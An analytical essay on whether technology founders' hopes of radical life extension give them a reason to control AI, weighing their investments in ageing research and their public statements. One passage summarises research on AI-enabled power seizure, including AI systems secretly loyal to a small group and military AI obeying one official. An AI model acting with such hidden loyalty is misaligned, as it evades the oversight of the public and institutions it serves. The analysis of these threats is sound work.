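# Does wanting to live much longer give technology founders a reason to control AI?

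## What is the claim, and what would have to be true?

Several founders of large technology companies have funded research on ageing. Some leaders of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also expect AI to lengthen human life a great deal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts that AI will double the human lifespan, according to *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* by the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025). One could infer that a very rich person who wants decades more of life has a reason to control AI.

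The inference is a reply to the reassuring thought that the head of an AI company would gain little by seizing power, because he is already so rich. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, comes close to this thought. It says that preventing AI from concentrating power is in the interest of almost everyone, including most people who are powerful now and might lose out to rivals. Its point is more about risk than about having enough, and 80,000 Hours still ranks the danger among the world's most pressing problems. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* supports the thought in a different way. It argues that once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, people without money will lose most of their means of influence, and present inequalities of power may become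 permanent. If so, someone who starts with billions would stay powerful without seizing control.

The reply is that a billionaire can pay for excellent doctors, but nobody yet sells a treatment that gives a healthy person thirty more years. If AI could produce one, he would have a lot to gain.

Both sides are relying on diminishing marginal utility: each further unit of a good adds less to a person's welfare than the one before. The effect is strong for money and much weaker for healthy years. As a toy calculation, suppose the welfare of a year is the natural logarithm of that year's spending divided by $1,000. Someone who spends $100 million a year scores about 11.5, and at $1 billion a year he would score 13.8, a fifth more. If he has forty years left, spending ten times as much every year would add as much welfare as living eight more years at the old level. The logarithm is only an assumption,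 and it would not fit someone who values rank for its own sake. Still, a person who would take no risk to gain another fortune might plausibly take some to gain another thirty years of life.

### Longer lives

Radical life extension means lengthening healthy life by decades or more by slowing, stopping or reversing ageing, the process that makes cancer, heart disease and dementia all more likely at seventy than at thirty. It is more ambitious than curing a single disease or lengthening only healthspan, the number of years a person spends in good health. For example, a drug that postponed dementia by five years without delaying death would lengthen healthspan but not lifespan.

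A related idea, longevity escape velocity, explains why dates matter so much in this debate. FoundMyFitness' *How AI Could Accelerate Longevity Research* defines it in the usual way, as a hypothetical point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. Suppose a woman of sixty can expect to live 25 more years. A year later she would ordinarily expect about 24, but if medicine has added a year and a half in the meantime, she expects 25.5. Her remaining life expectancy keeps growing for as long as that pace holds. The term makes this sound more secure than it is, since a rocket past escape velocity needs no more fuel, whereas medical progress can stall in any year. Still, if medicine does reach that point, someone who dies two years too early misses what may be decades of extra life.

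### Degrees of control

Control of AI is the power to decide what the most capable AI does and who may use it. This power comes in degrees, and people arguing about founders easily shift from the mildest to the most extreme.

The mildest form of control is running a company. A chief executive sets research priorities and decides what to release, but other people can remove him. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. He returned with Microsoft's backing, as Farrell notes, and his opponents on the board lost their seats. A controlling stake gives firmer control, because no board can dismiss an owner who holds most of the votes. He must still obey the law and find capital, and his customers can go to a rival.

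Excluding others is different because it means the most capable systems are no longer for sale. 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some models without releasing them, and thinks access to the best could become very limited if capabilities grow more dangerous or competition weakens. *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how this could happen inside a project if chief executives or officials demanded exclusive access on grounds of security or productivity.

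The strongest form of control is seizing power, which means taking control of a state or of decisive AI capability by illegitimate means. Forethought's extreme case is one person with millions of superintelligent AI systems helping him take over. People who plan coups have always needed many others to go along, and an AI workforce might remove that need. 80,000 Hours describes several routes, including military AI trained to obey one official rather than the law, and AI systems secretly loyal to a small group.

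A founder who only wants his company to work on ageing needs the powers of a chief executive or owner, which he may already have. The dispute is about whether wanting to live longer could lead him to go further, to exclusion or seizure.

### Four conditions

For that wish to be a reason to control AI, four things have to hold at once:

1. The person strongly wants a longer life.
2. AI is needed to get it in time, before he dies.
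3. Control supplies something that a paying customer would lack.
4. That gain outweighs the risk of seeking control.

Any one of these conditions can be false even if the others are true. For example, a founder may want to live to 150 and be right that only AI can make that possible, but do just as well by buying the treatment on the market, without any control over the AI that helped develop it.

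To compare control with being a customer, suppose the founder has 30 years left and a future treatment would add 40 (all the numbers here are invented). As a customer, he has an 80 percent chance of getting the treatment in time, so he can expect 62 years. With control, his chance is 90 percent, and he can expect 66. Control therefore adds four years rather than 40, because he would probably have got the treatment anyway. If he has a probability *q* of dying in the attempt to gain control, the attempt is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*) × 66 is greater than 62, so *q* must be below about 6 percent.

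The number of extra years that would justify a founder's attempt to control AI depends on how much control he seeks. A billionaire can buy more shares with money he will hardly miss, so even a small gain in years could justify the purchase. A coup could get him imprisoned or killed, so the gain would have to be large.

A founder can also have a motive to control AI without having a good reason to. He might, for example, wrongly believe that AI will cure ageing within ten years. Evidence about biology can help show whether that belief is true, but we need evidence about the founder to know whether he holds it and acts on it.

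### Who has linked the fear of death to AI

One post on an internet forum argued that even optimistic AI researchers admit some chance that AI will kill everyone, and that money does not fully explain why they carry on. The poster saw a deeper cause: they expect ageing to kill them anyway and feel they have nothing to lose. The post quoted the blogger Tim Urban, who had described his own caution about AI giving way at the thought of not dying. A commenter objected that there is no evidence that the wish to defeat ageing is the psychological motive behind the AI race, and that humanity shows no inclination to make ageing a priority. The poster conceded the lack of evidence and called the idea speculation, but added that evidence is very hard to get because people do not talk openly about wanting to live forever.

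If both silence and denial are compatible with a hidden wish, as that defence holds, then no statement could count against the wish, and only conduct could test for it. The post was also about haste rather than control. The poster proposed reversing ageing in humans before AGI arrives, so that the people building AI would have long lives to lose and would take more care.

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future, has apparently made a similar suggestion. *Alex P's Shortform* paraphrases her as saying in an interview that many people may oppose slowing AI down because they see AGI as a genie that will solve longevity. This second-hand account also concerns the speed of AI development rather than control of it.

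The publisher's blurb for *More Everything Forever* (2025), by the science writer Adam Becker, connects the wish to escape death with power more directly. It describes Silicon Valley's obsessions with escaping death and building AI as "about oligarchic power". According to Farrell's review, Becker traces the hopes now attached to AI back to science fiction and analytic philosophy, by way of the novelist Vernor Vinge, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The result is what Becker calls an "ideology of technological salvation", the belief that if AI can be made to share human aims, technology will solve every other problem, including death. Becker thinks this vision is implausible and morally fraught, according to Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*.

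A history of ideas can explain where a hope came from without establishing that a particular founder acts on it. Farrell thinks most people in this community are probably no more hypocritical than anyone else, and he notes that founders have a more ordinary reason to ignore criticism, since their next round of funding depends on it. The blurb's phrase also fits the inference badly, because in the inference long life is the goal and control is the means. If the talk of escaping death is really "about" power, then power is the goal, and a founder would want it whether or not he hoped to live to 150.

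Farrell compares today's AI leaders with Renaissance alchemists, who promised gold and an elixir of long life and won the support of Rudolf II, the Holy Roman Emperor. Rudolf was a patron who paid and got nothing in return. He could fund alchemy without practicing it himself or shutting other European courts out of it.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the broadest version of the argument. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies which, they say, drive the race to build AGI: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The argument includes life extension through transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to transcend their biological limits. Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle. Gebru and Torres trace its roots to eugenics, a claim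 made in the subtitle of their paper, which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. In a public conversation, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that the movement's accelerationists and its "doomers" share one picture of the future, which includes "becoming immortal". They differ over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. In a passage quoted in Sirius's *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres calls superintelligent AGI the most straightforward way to realise that future.

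The people and money do overlap. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, says Peter Thiel invested early in DeepMind and provided more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. The guide also acknowledges that many AI researchers have never heard of these ideologies. The claim is about the people who set the goals and provide the funding.

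Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, replies that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of the people having it. Republicans and Democrats share the premises of liberal democracy but disagree about nearly everything else. Similarly, Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen both assume that AI will shape the future more than almost any other technology, yet Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen holds that delay causes deaths AI could have prevented. Brennan was writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, and so is not a neutral party. The objection is still a good one, at least against inferring a founder's plans from his associates.

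### Wanting AI, wanting it soon, wanting to control it

Yudkowsky's position shows most clearly that wanting to live much longer, wanting advanced AI to exist, and wanting it soon are three separate wishes, and that one need not lead to the next. He hopes humanity will gain perfect health and immortality, and he has looked to AI to deliver them. He therefore wants advanced AI to exist, provided people first learn to build it safely. He does not want it soon, because he expects AI built with present knowledge to kill everyone.

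Andreessen's argument for developing AI soon gives no one a reason to own it. If the goal is to get cures to the sick quickly, several competing developers might achieve that better than one that has shut the others out. An ageing founder who wants cures soon could reason the same way and invest in all of them.

Wanting to control AI needs a separate argument, and the one AI companies have used is about safety. According to Farrell, OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit because they thought commercial interests could not be trusted to get AGI right. Some of its staff later left to found Anthropic, which was supposed to take the risks more seriously. Gebru and Torres are suspicious of this reasoning. In Globaia's summary, they regard the threat of apocalypse as a justification for leaving the work to the "right" people. Whether or not the safety argument is sincere, someone could accept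 it without any interest in living much longer. A founder who pays for research on ageing and also fights to keep his seat at an AI company may be acting on the safety argument, or may just want to keep running what he built.

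## How much have technology founders invested in research on ageing?

The first of the four conditions is that the founder strongly wants a longer life. Paying for research on ageing is some evidence that he does, and better evidence than saying so in an interview, because it costs him something. Technology founders have put billions of dollars into such research. The headline sums can mislead, though, because they often mix a founder's own money with other investors' money, and because even a very large sum can be a small part of his fortune.

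### The reprogramming companies

Much of the recent money has gone into cellular reprogramming, which means switching on a few genes to return an adult cell to a younger state. Contrary Research traces the idea to the biologist Shinya Yamanaka, who in 2006 identified four proteins that turn an adult cell into something like an embryonic stem cell. A fully reprogrammed skin cell is no longer a skin cell, so partial reprogramming stops before the cell loses its type, in the hope of producing a younger skin cell.

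Altos Labs is by far the largest company in this field. It launched on 19 January 2022 with $3 billion in committed funding, according to BioWorld. Investors had promised this money, but Altos had not necessarily received or spent it. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) calls Altos probably the largest bioscience start-up ever.

The sum invested in Altos is better established than the identities of the investors. MIT Technology Review (2021) confirmed that the technology investor Yuri Milner and his wife Julia had invested through a foundation, but its only sources for the involvement of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, were people the company had briefed. Fortune (2026) still wrote that Altos "reportedly" counts Bezos as an early backer. By October 2026, Heidi Ledford's feature for *Nature*, republished by Portside as *How Tech Billionaires Are Disrupting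 Biomedical Science* (2026), named Milner and Bezos among the investors without that qualification. The amount each man invested is not public.

Altos had no drug candidates when it launched. It hired university scientists on lavish salaries and promised them freedom to study how cells age. Longevity.Technology's *Is Altos Labs gearing up for clinical trials?* reports that it more recently recruited Joan Mannick, an experienced drug developer, to turn that science into therapies. Fight Aging!'s *Partial Reprogramming Concern Altos Labs is Becoming Less Stealthy* (2026) noted that the company had begun to court publicity, and guessed that it was under pressure to show results, since a company with $3 billion hardly needs publicity to raise money. Life Biosciences, a rival with fewer than twenty employees according to Fortune, had just begun the first human trial of partial reprogramming, in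 patients with damaged optic nerves.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences in 2021. The company aims to add ten years to healthy human life, and his investment was all of its initial funding. Retro announced the funding in April 2022 without naming the source, and Altman's role became public in March 2023 (Prakash, 2023, *The tech mogul who gave the world ChatGPT is investing $180 million*).

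Retro's most advanced drug is a pill meant to restart autophagy, the process by which cells break down and recycle their damaged parts. In 2025 it entered a Phase I trial, the small first stage of human testing. Retro is also trying to replace old blood stem cells with new ones, and it has worked with OpenAI on using AI to design proteins for reprogramming.

In January 2025, Retro Biosciences said it was raising $1 billion, some of it from Altman (Greenfield, 2025, *Sam Altman-backed AI biotech announces $1 billion for its lofty goal*). Sixteen months later, the company announced the "initial close" of a financing round led by 4P Capital (Retro Biosciences, 2026, *Next Phase*). The announcement gives the company's valuation before the new money, $1.8 billion, but not the sum raised.

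Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, founded NewLimit in 2021 with the investor Blake Byers and the computational biologist Jacob Kimmel. Armstrong and Byers together committed the first $110 million. The company raised another $40 million in 2023 and $130 million in 2025, according to pharmaphorum's *NewLimit raises $435m for liver trials, and other financings*. In 2026 it raised $435 million more at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to Fitt Insider's *NewLimit Advances Age Reversal* (June 2026). These sums total $715 million.

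NewLimit's first medicine is for the liver. Tiny fat particles carry RNA into liver cells, which use it to make transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off. NewLimit says a prototype has reversed ageing in old human liver cells, and the company plans to start its first human trial in 2027.

The company's latest round shows why the amount raised is a poor measure of anyone's wish to live longer. Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that Peter Thiel co-founded, led the round. A venture firm invests mostly other people's money and has to earn a return on it. Another participant, Eli Lilly Ventures, invests for a drug company, not for a person who might hope to live longer. Investors also had an ordinary commercial reason to join, since NewLimit's notice describes the market for medicines against ageing as orders of magnitude larger than the market for traditional ones. The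 founders' known contribution is the first $110 million, about 15 percent of the total.

### Older bets

Founders were paying for research on ageing long before reprogramming became popular. Thiel gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit longevity foundation in 2006, according to Prakash. Greenfield reports that Thiel has funded the Methuselah Foundation, which aims to make "90 the new 50 by 2030". Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, started even earlier, through the Ellison Medical Foundation.

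Google co-founder Larry Page set up Calico in 2013 as a division of the company to study ageing. Google paid for it, so its shareholders bore most of the cost and Page gave up little himself. According to a British tabloid article on the SENS Research Foundation's website, Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, invested more than £600 million in Calico. The article does not separate Brin's money from Google's, so the figure is weak evidence of how much he invested himself.

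Unity Biotechnology tried to treat diseases of ageing by clearing out senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but stay in the body and harm the tissue around them. Bezos was an investor, according to Screenshot Media's *Jeff Bezos is reportedly funding Altos Labs, a new anti-ageing venture*. Unity raised $355 million but was delisted from the Nasdaq stock exchange in 2025, Quartz reports. BioAge Labs went public in 2024 but soon halted a trial of an obesity drug over safety concerns, and its shares fell well below their initial price.

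Someone who only wanted a good return had safer places to put his money than research on ageing, so these loss-making investments may show some interest in the result. But billionaires make many risky investments, and most have nothing to do with living longer.

### What the totals leave out

The best-known total is *The Wall Street Journal*'s September 2025 count of more than $5 billion from Silicon Valley billionaires over about 25 years. Quartz, which cites the figure, says it covers longevity start-ups, so it probably leaves out gifts to nonprofits, such as Thiel's. It also predates the 2026 funding rounds. If it includes the whole commitment to Altos, that company accounts for more than half of the total, and the rest of the field received perhaps $2 billion.

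A much larger number began to circulate in December 2026. The Swiss bank UBS (2026) identified 440 "moonshot" billionaires, people who commit significant money and time to ambitious ventures with very uncertain outcomes. They own $5.6 trillion, or 28.4 percent of all billionaire wealth. The headline of *‘Some of today’s billionaires seemingly want to live forever’* (Gioino, 2026) presents them as "betting on longevity and AI", and the title in the page's code describes all 440 as funding longevity.

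The group of 440 covers many fields besides longevity. AI accounts for nearly 40 percent of the group's wealth, followed by climate and energy technology. Longevity shares a category with biotechnology and bioengineering, and the other categories include space, robotics, digital assets and food, so a billionaire who builds rockets could be included without having any interest in longevity. The $5.6 trillion is the group's total wealth, not the amount it has invested in moonshots. The *Journal*'s $5 billion is less than a tenth of 1 percent of that total.

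UBS also surveyed 111 of its billionaire clients. Nearly three-quarters plan to put more into moonshots over the next fifteen years. The reasons they gave most often were long-term value, breakthrough innovation, lasting impact for future generations and solving major social or environmental problems. Some clients may not want to tell their bank that they fear death, but the survey does not support the idea that a wish for longer life drives this spending. The main support for that idea in the UBS report is a remark by the economist Joel Mokyr, who won a Nobel prize in 2025. He thinks research on doubling life expectancy is easy to fund, partly because "some of today's billionaires seemingly want to live forever" and partly because they can afford to lose the money.

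Founders spend far more on curing particular diseases, or on biology in general, than on ageing. Portside gives several examples. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the charity of Facebook co-founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, has so far put about $4 billion into basic science and other work, and it intends to add as much as $10 billion within ten years. OpenAI's nonprofit arm has pledged $25 billion for health, cures and "AI resilience". Brin has given more than $1 billion to research on Parkinson's disease, which is more than NewLimit has raised from all its investors.

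These sums don't belong in the longevity total. A cure for Parkinson's would greatly help people who have it, but it would not slow ageing in a healthy founder of sixty. The same goes for Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs, although Greenfield mentions it alongside Altos and Methuselah.

Investment in ageing research can also be overcounted, because the line between it and other medical research is not sharp. Retro's first drug is a possible treatment for Alzheimer's. The mission statement in Altos Labs' *About* covers reversing disease, injury and disability, but does not mention longer life. Some of the money that journalists count as a bid for immortality may be paying for fairly ordinary medicine.

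### How strong a wish?

To judge what a stake cost a founder, we need to compare it with his wealth. Bezos had $167.7 billion in 2022, according to InsideHook's *A Mysterious, Bezos-Backed Lab Claims It Will Cure Aging*. If he had supplied all $3 billion for Altos, that would have been 1.8 percent of his fortune. He must have supplied less, because Milner invested too.

That is a tiny sacrifice. In the toy calculation from the previous section, someone who spends $100 million a year for forty years and gives up 1.8 percent of it loses as much welfare as he would by dying about 23 days sooner. On those assumptions, paying for all of Altos would be worthwhile if it gave him one extra month of life. Someone as rich as Bezos could therefore fund it with only a mild wish to live longer, or on a whim.

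Milner is much less rich, with a fortune that the same tabloid article put at around £3 billion, or roughly $4 billion. If he invested $1 billion in Altos, which is purely a guess, that would have been about a quarter of his fortune. So we cannot tell from the size of the company how strongly anyone wishes to live much longer.

Altman's stake is the most striking, because he said that the $180 million he put into Retro and the $375 million he put into Helion, a nuclear fusion company, were basically all his liquid net worth. About 32 percent of that money went to Retro. In the toy calculation, giving up 32 percent of one's spending is as bad as losing about sixteen months of life. The investment was a serious commitment, although Retro's share of his total wealth was smaller, because liquid net worth leaves out holdings that he could not easily sell.

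Sam Altman invested about twice as much in the fusion company Helion as in Retro Biosciences, which researches ageing. This doesn't show that he cares more about fusion than about living longer, because the size of an investment also depends on how much money the company needs and how likely the investor thinks it is to succeed.

Founders' investment in ageing research looks even smaller next to spending on AI. Five billion dollars over 25 years averages $200 million a year, while large technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. At a conservative $300 billion a year, $200 million would cover about six hours of that spending. The average understates recent investment, since most of the longevity money is recent, but even if all $5 billion had come in one year, it would be less than 2 percent of that year's AI spending. The amount founders have invested therefore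 doesn't support National Geographic's description of the push against ageing as "approaching the scale of AI".

If AI spending counted as longevity spending on the grounds that AI will cure ageing, it would be impossible to test whether founders want to live much longer, because any AI investment would be evidence that they do. AI companies also have a simpler reason to spend, since customers pay for what they build.

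The simpler of two explanations for the small sums is that founders' wish to live longer is weak. Most people would like to live longer and do little about it, and billionaires may be no different. Steele (2026) comes close to this view in *Why billionaires could reverse ageing for everyone*, complaining that the ultra-rich spend freely on treatments for themselves while most of them fail to invest in the science that might work. He says researchers have plenty of ideas that slow ageing in worms, flies and mice, yet nobody has run a clinical trial to test whether any treatment meaningfully slows ageing in people.

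Altman takes metformin, a cheap diabetes drug whose benefits for healthy people remain largely untested. A large trial would be expensive but would cost far less than Altos, so a founder who badly wanted to know whether his pills worked could pay for one.

The other possibility is that founders strongly want to live longer, but the field could not have used much more money. The number of scientists who understand how cells age is limited, and a rich newcomer may raise their salaries without adding to their number. Experiments on ageing are also slow. Life Biosciences, a tiny company, reached patients with partial reprogramming while Altos, with its $3 billion, was still better known for its laboratories than for any medicine. If the field lacks knowledge rather than money, a second company like Altos might do very little to lengthen anyone's life.

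This explanation seems to me <br>

more convincing for basic research than for clinical trials. A trial needs patients, doctors and years of follow-up, all of which money can buy, and by Steele's account there are treatments waiting for one. Retro's fundraising points the same way. The company announced its search for $1 billion in January 2025 and was still only at an initial close in May 2026. It had projects to spend the money on, and any of several billionaires could have written the whole cheque.

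A founder might also hold back because he expects others to fund the research. If Altos succeeds, Bezos will not be the only person who can buy the treatment, and billionaires who invested nothing could be among the first customers. A founder could therefore want another thirty years very much and still invest nothing, so low spending is weaker evidence that he lacks that wish. But it also suggests that he is content to buy the treatment once others have developed it.

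If founders have only a weak wish to live much longer, the argument that this wish gives them a reason to control AI fails. If the wish is strong and money alone cannot speed up the biology, they have a reason to look for something else that can, and AI is the obvious candidate. That would explain an interest in AI research on ageing. Altman has pursued such research by having OpenAI work with Retro, and he did not need to shut anyone else out of AI to do so.

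Altman is also the only one of these investors known to have invested a large share of his liquid wealth, and the only one who runs a frontier AI developer. The sizes of Bezos's and Milner's stakes are unknown. So far, the only spending evidence among these investors that a strong wish for longer life goes together with a leading position in AI is Altman's $180 million investment.

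## What have technology leaders said about ageing and death?

Founders' investments don't show how strongly most of them want to live longer, so we also need to look at what they have said. They have talked about three hopes: living longer themselves, longer lives for everyone, and cures for particular diseases. Only a hope of living longer himself is direct evidence that a founder meets the first condition. A founder who wants longer lives for everyone presumably includes himself, but he may want them only for humanitarian reasons, as he might want an end to malaria.

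Press lists of famous quotations are little use as evidence. Lorenzetti (2016), in *The Obsession With ‘Curing’ Aging Is Now Big Business*, reports that Larry Ellison called mortality "incomprehensible", Sergey Brin hoped to "cure death" and Peter Thiel wanted to live to 120, but does not say when or where they said so. Without those details, nobody can check whether "cure death" was a serious goal or a joke.

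### Sam Altman

The goal of ten more healthy years, which people often attribute to Altman, belongs to Retro Biosciences. Business Insider quotes the company's aim to "increase healthy human lifespan by ten years", and MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2023) describes the mission as adding ten years to the average lifespan. In both descriptions, the goal is a longer life for people in general.

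Altman explained his interest in ageing by describing experiments on mice that made him curious around 2015. Researchers had surgically joined old mice to young ones so that they shared blood, and the old mice seemed to grow partly younger. Altman was then running Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, and he asked his staff to look into research on ageing. *Can Ageing be Prevented?* (2023) quotes him as saying that the field might hold a secret "easier to find than we think". Y Combinator started a course for biotech companies in 2018 and invited those with "radical anti-aging schemes" to apply. An investor could talk as Altman did about any neglected field, whether or not he was worried about his own death.

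Retro's chief executive, Joe Betts-LaCroix, says the aim is to "reduce human misery". According to Greenfield, he pointed out that no amount of money can buy someone with Alzheimer's a cure, because nobody knows one. This is close to the argument that a billionaire has a lot to gain from AI because he cannot yet buy thirty more years. But Betts-LaCroix was explaining why people should fund research, and his point is not a reason to control AI.

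In March 2018 Altman was one of 25 people who had paid a deposit to Nectome, a start-up that wanted to preserve human brains in microscopic detail. He told MIT Technology Review that he was pretty sure minds would be digitised in his lifetime, and added, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud." Nectome planned to connect a dying customer to life support, anaesthetise him and pump embalming chemicals through the arteries in his neck while he was still alive. The founders described the process as "100% fatal", according to Fortune (2018). They hoped that someone could later reconstruct the customer's memories from the connections between his brain cells.

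No other head of a frontier AI developer has spoken so directly about his own survival, though this assumes that a digital copy of Altman would be Altman, which philosophers dispute. The deposit is weaker evidence than the remark. It was a refundable $10,000, compared with the $180 million he later put into Retro. Nectome was not yet selling the service and was using the waiting list to gauge demand. It was also going through Y Combinator, so Altman had a professional reason to help it look popular. A few weeks later, MIT ended its contract with the company (Korosec 2018, *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*).

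When Altman and others announced the data-centre project Stargate at the White House in January 2025, he predicted that AI would help cure diseases at an unprecedented rate.

### Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis

Amodei has made the most detailed forecast of longer lives by any head of an AI company. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, he predicts that AI will do nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out. He writes that within about a decade of very capable AI arriving, biology might end most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. At that point, he writes, medicine might reach "escape velocity", and most people alive today could live as long as they want, though he says this may not be biologically possible. He also thinks mind uploading is almost certainly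 possible in principle, but probably not in that period.

He presents all of this as a gain for humanity. He was born in 1983 and would be young enough to benefit, but he writes about his friends' children, who he hopes will think of disease the way people now think of scurvy.

In January 2025 Amodei called a doubling of the human lifespan "not at all crazy". According to a report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he said AI might make it possible in five to ten years if it would otherwise take a century. A year later the longevity entrepreneur Peter Diamandis told Elon Musk that Amodei was predicting a doubling within ten years, leaving out the "if" and the "might".

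Amodei says he cares about medicine because of his father's death. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that his father died of a rare illness in 2006, and that within four years a breakthrough raised the cure rate from 50 to 95 percent. Amodei moved from theoretical physics to biology. Later, while studying proteins in and around tumours, he came to think the problems were "beyond human scale" and would need hundreds or thousands of researchers. AI seemed to be the only technology that could fill the gap, in his view.

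He changed fields well over a decade before he had an AI company to promote, so this story is good evidence that he wants cures sooner, even if it is convenient for a man who sells AI. It is not much evidence that he wants to live to 150.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, talks about disease rather than ageing. In a *60 Minutes* interview in April 2025, he said that the end of disease was within reach, maybe within a decade or so, with the help of AI. Curing every disease would lengthen many lives, and if ageing counted as a disease, curing it would mean radical life extension. But a person can want to cure all diseases without seeking to live to 150 himself.

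### Elon Musk

Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, has argued for years that people should not live very long. At a *Wall Street Journal* event in December 2021, he said it was important for people to die, because most never change their minds and a society of people who lived forever might ossify. He repeated the point in 2022 to Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer, and warned of the "asphyxiation of society", according to Fox Business' *'Lonely' Elon Musk says humans shouldn't live longer, they will 'asphyxiate' society*. In the same interview, he said he would like to stay healthy for longer but was not afraid of dying. "I think it would come as a relief," NDTV quotes him as saying.

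In January 2026 Musk seemed to have changed his mind. On Diamandis's podcast he called "longevity or semi-immortality" an "extremely solvable problem", according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026). He reasoned that nobody has an old left arm and a young right arm, so something must make the whole body age at the same rate, and changing that program would make people live longer. Later that month, at Davos, the BlackRock chief executive Larry Fink asked him whether the two of them could reverse ageing. Musk again called the problem very solvable and said it was highly likely that people would find ways to extend life. But he also said that he had not "put much time into the aging stuff" and that there was "some benefit to death", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

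Musk's confidence that ageing is solvable doesn't really conflict with his old discomfort with longer lives, though Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says humans are ‘pre-programmed to die’ and longevity is ‘solvable’*, sees the two as contrary. Someone can think that a problem is easy to solve and that people would be better off leaving it alone, as many do about human cloning. Musk has hardly changed his mind about whether very long lives would be good. In the podcast where he called ageing solvable, he also said that "may you live forever" would be one of the worst curses anyone could receive, and he asked Diamandis how long he wanted people who had done bad things to live.

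When Musk was in his late forties, Diamandis used to predict that Musk would want longevity more in his sixties. Diamandis recalled this on the podcast, and Musk, by then 54, replied, "I want things to not hurt." He then talked about back pain and sleeping through the night without having to go to the bathroom.

By March 2026 Musk had softened a little. In Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk* (2026), he supported longer lives to "some degree". He still doubted that everyone should live forever, but wanted to avoid a long period of decline at the end. He said AI would solve everything people could think of, apparently including longevity (the machine-made transcript has "long jeopardy"). For himself, he wanted a cure for back pain. He had needed three operations on his neck because the first two went wrong. He expected AI and robots to give everyone on Earth better medical care than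 the richest person gets now.

Musk has said he wants a longer healthspan. He objects to a longer lifespan partly because, he has said, leaders who never die never make way for anyone else. The same objection would apply to an owner, such as Musk, who kept control of an AI company until he was 200.

### Zuckerberg, Page and Brin

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin do Google's parent company, Alphabet. In a public question-and-answer session on Facebook in 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking asked Zuckerberg which big scientific questions he would most like answered. Zuckerberg named what would enable people to live forever, how to cure all diseases and how the brain works. Given that range, his interest in living forever looks more like curiosity than a plan. A year later, he and Priscilla Chan announced a programme to cure, prevent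 or manage all disease by the end of the century. Zuckerberg was 32, so he would probably not live to see it succeed even if it finished on schedule. More recently, the couple have put AI at the centre of their biological research.

When Google launched Calico in 2013, Page told *Time* magazine that solving cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, and was therefore a smaller advance than people might think. This is a standard argument for studying ageing rather than single diseases, since someone saved from cancer at eighty may soon die of something else. Page was talking about averages and did not say how long he hoped to live.

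Brin's clearest statement is a 2008 blog post about his own health, in which he disclosed that he carries a mutation that greatly raises the risk of Parkinson's disease, which his mother had. He wrote that knowing this gave him a chance to reduce his risk and to support research. Self-interest is clearly part of the reason he later donated to Parkinson's research, and a respectable one. But he wanted to avoid one disease, and he did not mention AI.

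### Thiel, Ellison and Bezos

Thiel has objected to death more openly than anyone else here. In *The Education of a Libertarian*, a 2009 essay for the Cato Institute's online magazine, he wrote that he opposes confiscatory taxes, totalitarian collectives and the belief that every individual must die. The essay treats death as a political and philosophical matter and does not name AI as the remedy. In 2023 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that he had signed up for cryonics, which means freezing a dead body in the hope of reviving it later. He described this as more of an ideological statement than something he expected to work.

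Journalists also often connect Thiel with transfusions of young people's blood. Genetic Literacy Project's *The tech billionaires behind the immortality movement*, for example, says he "once outlined his interest" in them but doesn't quote him. Interest in the idea proves little, since Altman was also interested in the mouse research behind it.

Ellison was also at the Stargate announcement, where his company said it would help build the data centres. He then spoke of his hope of curing a particular disease, cancer. He said AI might help detect a cancer early and then design a vaccine for the patient's tumour within about two days.

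Jeff Bezos's best-known remark about death comes from his last letter to Amazon's shareholders as chief executive, in 2021. He quoted the biologist Richard Dawkins on how living things must work constantly to stave off death. Bezos used the passage as a metaphor for how companies and people must work to stay distinctive, because the world pulls them towards being typical. The remark is therefore poor evidence that he wants to live much longer.

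| Person | Main stated aim | Does he name AI as the means? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Longer healthy lives for everyone, cures, and his own survival through uploading | Yes, for cures |
| Amodei | Cures and longer lives for everyone | Yes |
| Hassabis | Cures for all diseases | Yes |
| Musk | Better health for himself and others, with doubts about very long lives | Yes |
| Zuckerberg | Cures for all diseases | Yes, in recent years |
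| Page | Longer average lives | No |
| Brin | Avoiding and curing Parkinson's | No |
| Thiel | Resisting death in general, with cryonics for himself | No |
| Ellison | Cures for cancer | Yes |
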